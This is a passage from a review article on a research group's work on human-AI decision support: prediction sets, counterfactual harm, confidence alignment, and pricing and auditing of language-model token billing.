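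Nobody can check this assumption directly, because a person can see a picture for the first time only once. The researchers did confirm a weaker version of it. Except on very easy pictures, people were more accurate on average with shorter lists that contained the correct answer.

The strict version takes away some of the expert's freedom to decide, because an expert who is sure that the answer is missing from the list must knowingly give a wrong one. Straitouri and her co-authors reply that experts already work under such limits. Automated systems on aircraft, for example, stop pilots from taking certain actions. In the 2022 paper they add that experts may need a way to switch the system off in extreme circumstances. They also argue that if people could choose answers outside the list, good results would again depend on knowing when to trust the system.

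The aircraft comparison is only partly convincing, because a limit on a plane's controls is meant to block dangerous actions, whereas a prediction set will sometimes exclude the correct answer, at a rate its designer chooses. The experimental result is a better argument, but it comes from members of the public looking at everyday objects. A doctor may have information about a patient that the classifier lacks, and may be better than these participants at judging when to choose an answer outside the list. The study cost £7,150, and the researchers note that repeating it at this scale with doctors would be expensive.

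### Better lists, and the harm they can do

Conformal prediction always lists the classifier's top one, two or more answers. De Toni and colleagues showed that the best list may leave out the top answer. In their example, three answers have probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%. The expert never confuses the second with the third, but often picks the first by mistake. If the first is true, the expert picks among all three at random. The best list from conformal prediction contains all three answers, and with it the expert is right 49% of the time. With only the second and third on the list, the expert is right whenever either is true, which is 60% of the time.

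Finding the best list is NP-hard, like finding the best rule for strategic applicants. The proof uses a network in which each point is an answer and a line joins any two answers that the expert never confuses. A good list is then a large group of points that are all connected to one another, and finding the largest such group is known to be hard. Even getting reasonably close to the best list is hard in the worst case.

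De Toni and colleagues therefore used a shortcut. It takes the classifier's top answer, then its top two, and so on, and within each group builds a list by repeatedly adding whichever answer most improves the expert's estimated accuracy. It keeps the best list it finds along the way. Because it also considers the lists that conformal prediction would produce, its estimated accuracy can't be lower than theirs. But unlike conformal prediction, it doesn't guarantee how often the list includes the correct answer. The tests used simulated experts, and the shortcut could reduce accuracy if the estimate of the experts' mistakes is wrong.

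The example also shows how a system can raise accuracy and still hurt some people. Whenever the first answer is true, the shorter list makes the expert wrong. In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) use the term *counterfactual harm* for cases where the system leads a person who would have been right alone into error. In the example, this happens in about 13% of cases, a third of the 40% in which the first answer is true.

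Average accuracy doesn't show this kind of harm. If a system raises a doctor's correct diagnoses from 76 in 100 to 82, it may have corrected six mistakes and caused none, or corrected ten and caused four, leaving four patients worse off than they would have been without it.

Under the same assumption about shorter lists, harm occurs exactly when the expert would have been right working alone and the list omits the correct answer. A hospital could therefore estimate the harm from records of doctors working alone, before anyone used the system. Straitouri and colleagues used this result to find settings that keep average harm below a chosen limit. On the distorted photographs, every system that restricted people's choices caused some harm, and a 1% limit ruled out the most accurate systems.

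If only the weaker, testable assumption holds, the method gives a range for the harm instead of a single figure, and the range is often wide. The method also treats all mistakes as equally bad, although missing a cancer is usually worse than a false alarm. Because the limit applies to the average, one group of patients could still suffer much more harm than another.

### Confidence that fits the person's own

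Many systems show a single prediction with a confidence value. Designers usually aim for calibration, so that events given a probability of 60% happen 60% of the time. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez proved that calibration may not be enough, even for a rational user. Their later paper, *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025), builds on that proof.

Suppose an AI gives each of 100 patients a 60% chance of having a disease, and 60 of them have it. Because of a misleading symptom, a doctor thinks the disease is likely in 50 of the patients, but only 20 of those are ill. Of the other 50, in whom the doctor thinks it unlikely, 40 are ill. The best policy is to treat only this second group, which is right for 70 of the 100 patients, but no sensible doctor would do that. A doctor who becomes more willing to treat as the AI's confidence or their own rises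 can do no better than treat everyone, which is right for 60.

In this group's papers, *human-alignment* is the degree to which an AI's confidence is consistent with the person's. The term doesn't refer to aligning AI with human values. With perfect human-alignment, the event never becomes less likely when one confidence rises and the other doesn't fall. The researchers measure the worst violation, which in this example is 80% − 40%, or 40 percentage points. One remedy is to calibrate the AI separately for each level of the person's confidence. The AI's confidence would then be 80% for patients for whom the doctor's confidence is low and 40% for the others, and the doctor could simply follow it.

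To test whether this matters in practice, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez had 703 people play a card game. In each of 24 rounds, players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile would be red or black. They then saw the AI's confidence that the card was red and could change their guess. The AI was always calibrated, but the researchers varied its human-alignment by showing some players misleading samples. In the least aligned group, players tended to see too few red cards when the pile had more reds than the AI's confidence implied, and too many when it had fewer.

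Players whose first guess was not the best one were at least 15 points more likely to end on the best guess in the two better-aligned groups than in the least aligned one. The groups also saw different samples of cards, so alignment may not explain the whole difference. A fourth group gives a fairer test because it saw cards as misleading as those in the least aligned group, but with an AI that the researchers had recalibrated using data from 302 of the 703 participants. Recalibration cut the worst alignment violation from 20 points to 12 but improved players' final guesses by only about 2 points.

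The researchers expect a larger effect from more thorough recalibration. So far, though, the evidence that human-alignment is associated with good decisions is much stronger than the evidence that adding it to an existing AI helps much. The card game also has known odds and needs no expertise, and its 24 rounds give players little time to learn the AI's quirks. People may adapt with practice, since Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, found that people could learn to use an AI's confidence even when it was reversed.

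*Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026), by Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, examines how quickly a decision maker can learn a good policy from experience. With four levels of human confidence and twelve of AI confidence, there are 48 combinations. Without human-alignment, the decision maker may need separate trial and error for each one, but if alignment is perfect, learning that acting is worthwhile at one combination is enough to know that it is also worthwhile whenever both confidences are at least as high.

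The researchers proved that this can make learning much faster. Their tests, which used data from the card game and a second set of 15,063 human predictions, suggest that some of the benefit remains when human-alignment is imperfect. But the learners in these tests were algorithms run on existing data, so it is not yet known whether people learn faster too.

### Narrowing choices over a series of decisions

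The studies so far treat each decision separately, but a doctor's choice today affects the options tomorrow. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025), by Straitouri, Tsirtsis, Ander Artola Velasco and colleagues, extends restricted lists to such cases. An AI scores every available action, and the system rescales the scores so that the highest is 1 and the lowest is 0. The person may then choose any action whose score is within ε of the highest. At ε = 1 they can choose any action, and near 0 they usually have to do what the AI would have done.

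The system also adds a small random bonus to every score except the best one. This makes average results change smoothly with ε, where otherwise a tiny change in ε could suddenly add or remove an action. A poor result at one setting is therefore evidence against nearby settings too. The researchers' search algorithm tries the middle of each range of settings, discards ranges that do clearly worse and splits the rest in half. It found good settings with fewer games than a search that tried all settings equally.

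They tested the system with a game in which a fire spreads across a forest of 100 tiles. At each step, the player chose one burning tile to put out, and the system greyed out the tiles it didn't allow. The 1,600 participants played 16,000 games. A player's score was the number of healthy tiles left at the end. At the system's best setting, 29.65% fewer tiles caught fire than when people played freely, and 2.31% fewer than when the AI played alone.

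This is complementarity, but most of the improvement over people alone came from the AI. The 2.31% gain is also from the best-performing setting, and picking the best setting can exaggerate such a small difference. The human contribution might be larger in real work, where a doctor can talk to the patient and learn things the AI doesn't know. In the game, the AI had the full state of the forest, so the experiment couldn't test this. It also couldn't test what happens when a blocked action would have prevented a disaster, because the worst possible outcome was a low score.

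## How far have the group's ideas spread?

So far the group's ideas have spread mainly through its own members, who have applied them to medicine, refugee resettlement and the pricing of AI models. Researchers elsewhere know the group's papers on triage and prediction sets, but the two 2026 papers discussed below that cite them discuss them in only a sentence or two. Two other large 2026 studies, on how people and AI could oversee AI systems together, cite none of the group's work.

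### Antibiotics, refugees and matching

Doctors treating a serious infection often have to choose an antibiotic before the laboratory knows which drugs the bacteria resist. Laboratories already use mass spectrometry to identify the species, and the same measurement contains clues about resistance. Wiesmann, Enders and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction of antimicrobial resistance from MALDI-TOF mass spectra using machine learning*, found that models could use these clues to predict resistance a day earlier than routine tests. Given one resistant and one susceptible sample, their models ranked the two correctly at least 80% of the time.

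Corvelo Benz, Miranda and colleagues (2025) applied conformal prediction to this problem in *Detecting Antimicrobial Resistance Through MALDI-TOF Mass Spectrometry with Statistical Guarantees*. De Waele, Menschaert and colleagues (2024) had already built models covering the whole range of species and drugs found in clinics, in *An antimicrobial drug recommender system using MALDI-TOF MS and dual-branch neural networks*, so the 2025 paper's new contribution is the statistical guarantee. Its aim also seems to have narrowed. Ecosyste.ms' *ConformalAMR*, a listing of the paper's code, gives an earlier title that included "drug recommendation", while the published title mentions only detecting resistance.

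The guarantee is probably also the hardest part to keep in practice. It can fail when new patients differ from earlier ones, and Wiesmann and colleagues found that resistance models need local data and regular retraining. A hospital that relied on another city's records, or on its own records from years ago, could get wrong answers more often than the guarantee allows.

Resettlement agencies have started to use algorithms that predict each refugee's chance of finding work in each location and choose the placements with the highest expected employment. In *Matchings, Predictions and Counterfactual Harm in Refugee Resettlement Processes* (2024), Seungeon Lee, Corvelo Benz, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez pointed out that such an algorithm can do worse than the placements it replaces, because it favours locations where its predictions are too high. They changed the predictions as little as possible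 so that, for past groups of refugees, the algorithm would have done no worse than the actual placements. They then trained a second model to make similar corrections for new groups. The tests used synthetic refugees, so they don't show that the method would help real ones.

The group has better evidence for a related system. Adrian Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Corvelo Benz, Oliver and colleagues applied triage to matching in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity in Matching Tasks* (2025). Their algorithm makes the matches it is most confident about and leaves the rest to a person. In a study where 800 participants made live decisions, the combination did better than either the people or the algorithm alone. The earlier triage work relied on old labels instead of live decisions.

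### Why paying per token rewards dishonesty

The group's newest subject, how companies charge for language models, is similar to its earlier work on loans. That work studied how applicants respond to a bank's lending rule, and the new work studies how companies respond to the pricing rule.

LLM providers usually charge a fixed price per token, but the same text can be split into tokens in several ways. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers "Damascus" using two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". The provider could report four, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and charge twice as much. Its costs depend on the tokens the model actually generated, so the extra revenue is all profit. The user sees the same word either way and can't tell which split the model used.

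Competition can make this worse. A dishonest provider could advertise half an honest rival's price per token and report twice as many tokens. It would earn the same amount per answer but look cheaper, and so win customers from the rival.

One remedy is to make providers reveal the probability of each token, so that users can challenge an unlikely split. Many providers let a model choose only among its more probable tokens, so some splits would be impossible. Artola Velasco and colleagues proved that finding the longest split that still looks possible is NP-hard. But a provider doesn't need the longest one. The researchers' simple algorithm repeatedly splits tokens, starting with those latest in the model's vocabulary, and then checks once whether the result is plausible. If it isn't, the provider reports the true split.

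They tried this on 600 real user prompts with a small Llama model. The provider could overcharge by up to 11.2% when the model could choose from nearly all its possible tokens, but by only 0.28% under the tightest limit they tried. They set the model's randomness fairly high, as a user might for creative writing, and the trick works less well at lower settings. The study shows that a provider could profit from cheating, but it isn't evidence that any company does.

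The proposed solution is to charge by the character. The argument is short:

1. To remove the incentive, every way of splitting a text must cost the same. Otherwise the provider would report the most expensive one.
2. One possible split is into single characters, because nearly all models have a token for each character.
3. If the total price is the sum of the token prices, the price of any text must therefore equal the sum of the prices of its characters.

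If every character costs the same, then

price = number of characters × price per character

"Damascus" has eight letters, so it costs eight times the price of one letter however the provider splits it into tokens. To keep its average profit margin, a provider can multiply its old price per token by the average number of tokens per character. For example, if a token averages four characters, $8 per million tokens becomes $2 per million characters.

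*Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* was accepted in 2026 by ICML, a leading machine learning conference. According to the conference's plain-language summary, charging by the character would also partly correct an unfairness to people who use languages other than English, because models tend to split their text into more tokens. But companies' costs would still depend on tokens, so their profits would vary from answer to answer. Charging by the character also wouldn't stop a provider from making its model wordier or billing for hidden reasoning.

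### Auditing and wasted computation

If companies keep charging per token, an auditor could check their reports. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, designed a test for this. The auditor sends the provider a prompt and then estimates how many tokens the model would use, on average, to write the text that came back. The evidence E is the reported number minus this estimate. The auditor starts with a score of 1 and updates it after each answer:

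new score = old score × (1 + λE)

λ sets how strongly the score changes with each answer. If the provider is honest, E averages zero and the score has no tendency to rise. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, so an auditor who accepts a 5% risk of a false accusation can flag the provider at that point. If λ is 0.1 and every answer shows exactly one extra token, the score grows by 10% each time and passes 20 after 32 answers. In experiments with several open models and ways of cheating, the test detected dishonest providers within about 70 answers.

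The auditor needs the model's token probabilities, which are available for open models but usually not for commercial ones. Artola Velasco and colleagues suggest that regulators could require access, and cite a rule in the EU's AI Act that lets authorities inspect source code. But that rule applies only to high-risk systems, and only after other checks have failed, so using it for billing would be hard to justify.

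A company can also overcharge without lying. It can make the model do more work than the answer is worth, such as reasoning at length or writing several answers and picking the best. In an example from *Test-Time Compute Games* (Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026), a provider can run its model at a low or high setting and charges 25% more than its costs, and the user values each percentage point of accuracy at 2 cents.

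| Setting | Accuracy | Provider's cost | Price | Provider's profit | User's benefit after paying | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 70% | $0.25 | $0.31 | $0.06 | $1.09 | $1.15 |
| High | 90% | $1.00 | $1.25 | $0.25 | $0.55 | $0.80 |

The low setting is better overall, but the high one is four times as profitable for the provider. The only rival's best offer is worth about 38 cents to the user, so the provider can choose the high setting and still keep the user. In experiments with open models, the researchers found that markets like this could be up to 19% inefficient.

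They propose an auction in which providers bid a price and an expected quality, and the payment depends on how much better the winner is than the runner-up. This gives the winner a reason to choose the setting with the greatest total benefit. The auction guarantees the user at least the benefit the second-best provider could offer, though that may not be much. In the example, the rival could offer at most 50 cents of benefit without losing money. A user who got exactly that would get 5 cents less than the current 55, and the provider would take the whole gain. With more competitors, users should do better. Someone would have to check that providers deliver the quality they bid.

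In September 2026 Gomez Rodriguez announced that NeurIPS had accepted this paper. AISTATS, another machine learning conference, had accepted the auditing paper in January. Other researchers are also studying how providers might cheat, for example by adding fake reasoning or secretly using a cheaper model. But academic acceptance is weak evidence that companies will change their prices, and they have an obvious reason not to.

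### Who deserves credit for triage?

Several teams developed the idea of dividing cases between models and people at about the same time. *Predict Responsibly*, by David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel, introduced "learning to defer" in 2018. Their model learns to pass some cases to a person, taking into account where that person tends to be accurate or biased. Maithra Raghu and colleagues wrote about triage in 2019.

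In 2020, the year of De's first papers on triage, Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag published *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*. They treated "defer" as one more answer a classifier could give, and showed how to train the classifier and the deferral rule together. That same year, Bryan Wilder, Eric Horvitz and Ece Kamar published a method for training models to complement people.

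Gomez Rodriguez's group therefore can't take credit for the basic idea. Its clearest contribution is Okati and colleagues' method for training neural networks when experts' time is limited.

Recent papers tend to treat all this as one body of work. Byun and Wilder's *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) cites Okati's triage paper and Straitouri's first prediction-set paper in the same sentence as work by Madras, Mozannar and Sontag. *COMPLLLM* (2026), by Guo, Hartline and colleagues, cites five of the group's papers in two sentences, listing Okati's under learning to defer and the other four among algorithms that use human knowledge that a model lacks.

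Both papers cite the group's work respectfully but in passing, and neither builds on its methods. Guo and colleagues don't compare their approach with those methods, partly because they are solving a different problem. They want to search a text for useful facts that an earlier recommendation missed.

### What happened when others tested short lists?

Independent studies of prediction sets give mixed results. *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024), by Dongping Zhang and colleagues at Northwestern University, reports a large preregistered online experiment that compared conformal prediction sets with a model's single best guess and with sets of a fixed size. On easy images, people given conformal sets were no more accurate than the others and sometimes less accurate. Conformal sets helped most with images unlike those the model had trained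 on, especially when the sets were small.

Jesse Cresswell and colleagues found a clearer benefit in a randomised trial, *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024). People were more accurate with conformal lists than with fixed-length lists that contained the right answer equally often. A likely reason is that people can judge the model's uncertainty from the length of a conformal list. But in a follow-up, *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, Cresswell and colleagues found that the lists could help some groups of people more than others and so make decisions less fair. The limit that Gomez Rodriguez's group places on counterfactual harm has the same weakness.

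These studies offered the lists as advice. They support the general idea that prediction sets can help, but they don't test the group's more unusual claim that people do better when they *must* choose from the list. The evidence for that claim still comes mainly from the group's own experiments.

### AI oversight

Safety researchers want people to catch harmful or deceptive behaviour by AI systems, and some hope that people and AI can do this better together. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested this on questions about facts, long documents, reasoning and deception. GPT-5-mini alone answered 68.9% correctly, and the majority answer from several people was correct 49.9% of the time. Choosing between the two answers according to their confidence raised the score to 69.3%, a difference too small for the study to detect reliably.

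In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) followed this with a study of 3,957 questions, using 416 human raters. People and Anthropic's Sonnet had similar scores, 62.5% and 65.3%, but often got different questions right. Someone who always knew which to trust would have scored 78.0%. In practice, the methods for choosing between human and AI answers averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two, even when the researchers picked the best method for each setting after seeing the test results.

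Both studies also tried short lists of answers. Shi and colleagues showed people three possible answers from the model, with reasons for each. On questions the model got wrong by itself, human accuracy was 20.6% with the lists and 36.7% without them. When the model's top answer was wrong but another on the list was right, people rarely picked the right one. On a set of questions about lying, they did so only 11% of the time.

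This suggests that a list may not protect people from the model's mistakes. But it doesn't directly test the group's systems, because these lists had a fixed length, came with persuasive explanations, and weren't tuned to the people using them. It is also unclear whether the raters were randomly assigned to the different versions.

Neither paper cites any work by Gomez Rodriguez's group. Both cite Mozannar and Sontag, and Xu and colleagues also cite Zhang's study of conformal prediction sets. Shi and colleagues discuss algorithmic triage by name but credit Raghu and a later medical study. Rishub Jain led both projects and several people worked on both, so the omissions come from one research programme rather than two independent teams. Still, this programme's questions are the closest to the group's own.

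The group's decision support has seen little use in professional practice either. None of the experiments tested it with staff making real decisions in a hospital, company or public body. The closest the group came to everyday use was the driving-test trial in its separate work on memory.

### Do people still add anything?

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone posed a serious challenge to this field in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). They combined 370 results from 106 experiments and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by a little under a quarter of a standard deviation. Teams tended to gain when the person was better than the AI and lose when the AI was better. Teams also did worse on decisions, the group's main subject, than on creative tasks.

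The group's work is in effect a reply that the design of the support is what matters, since triage and restricted lists don't require people to know when to trust a model. The meta-analysis covers studies published up to June 2023, so it predates most of the group's large experiments.

Guo and colleagues offer some independent support. In their study, people judged whether replies in online conversations were toxic. They were right 49.8% of the time without help and 48.2% with predictions from a strong model. When a different system pointed out relevant features that an earlier recommendation had missed, they were right 60.9% of the time. The type of help mattered, though the type that improved accuracy was different from the group's.

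Byun and Wilder explain why good design may not be enough when a scientist doesn't know how accurately an AI predicts experiments. If the AI tends to be wrong in the opposite direction from the scientist, using its predictions cautiously is sure to help. But if both tend to be too optimistic about the same experiments, the scientist can be sure of a benefit only if the AI is good enough, or the scientist's own judgment poor enough, to make up for the shared error. Byun and Wilder found that people and language models tended to make similar errors in real forecasting data. The group's methods avoid part of this problem by measuring the person and the AI on past cases, but that requires many cases with known answers.

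Some researchers doubt that the right goal is complementarity, where a person and an AI together do better than either alone. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, point out that a poor doctor and a poor model could achieve it and still be too inaccurate to use. A small gain might also not justify the extra time and effort. They would treat complementarity as one piece of evidence that a system is reliable, alongside factors such as fairness and cost.

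Stronger AI makes the group's goal harder to reach. If a model is right 98% of the time, even a perfect human partner can add only 2 percentage points, and a person who wrongly overrules it in 3 cases out of 100 will make the results worse. Shi and colleagues had trouble finding tasks that left people enough room to contribute. They rejected two tests because models already scored 95.8% and 96% on them, and high scores were the most common reason for leaving a test out.

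The best remaining argument for human involvement, based on their data, is that people and models make different mistakes. Choosing perfectly between a person's answer and a model's would have given 78% to 79% accuracy on the test questions, compared with 75% for choosing perfectly between two models. A person would therefore have been a more useful second opinion than another model, provided someone could tell when to follow the person's answer.
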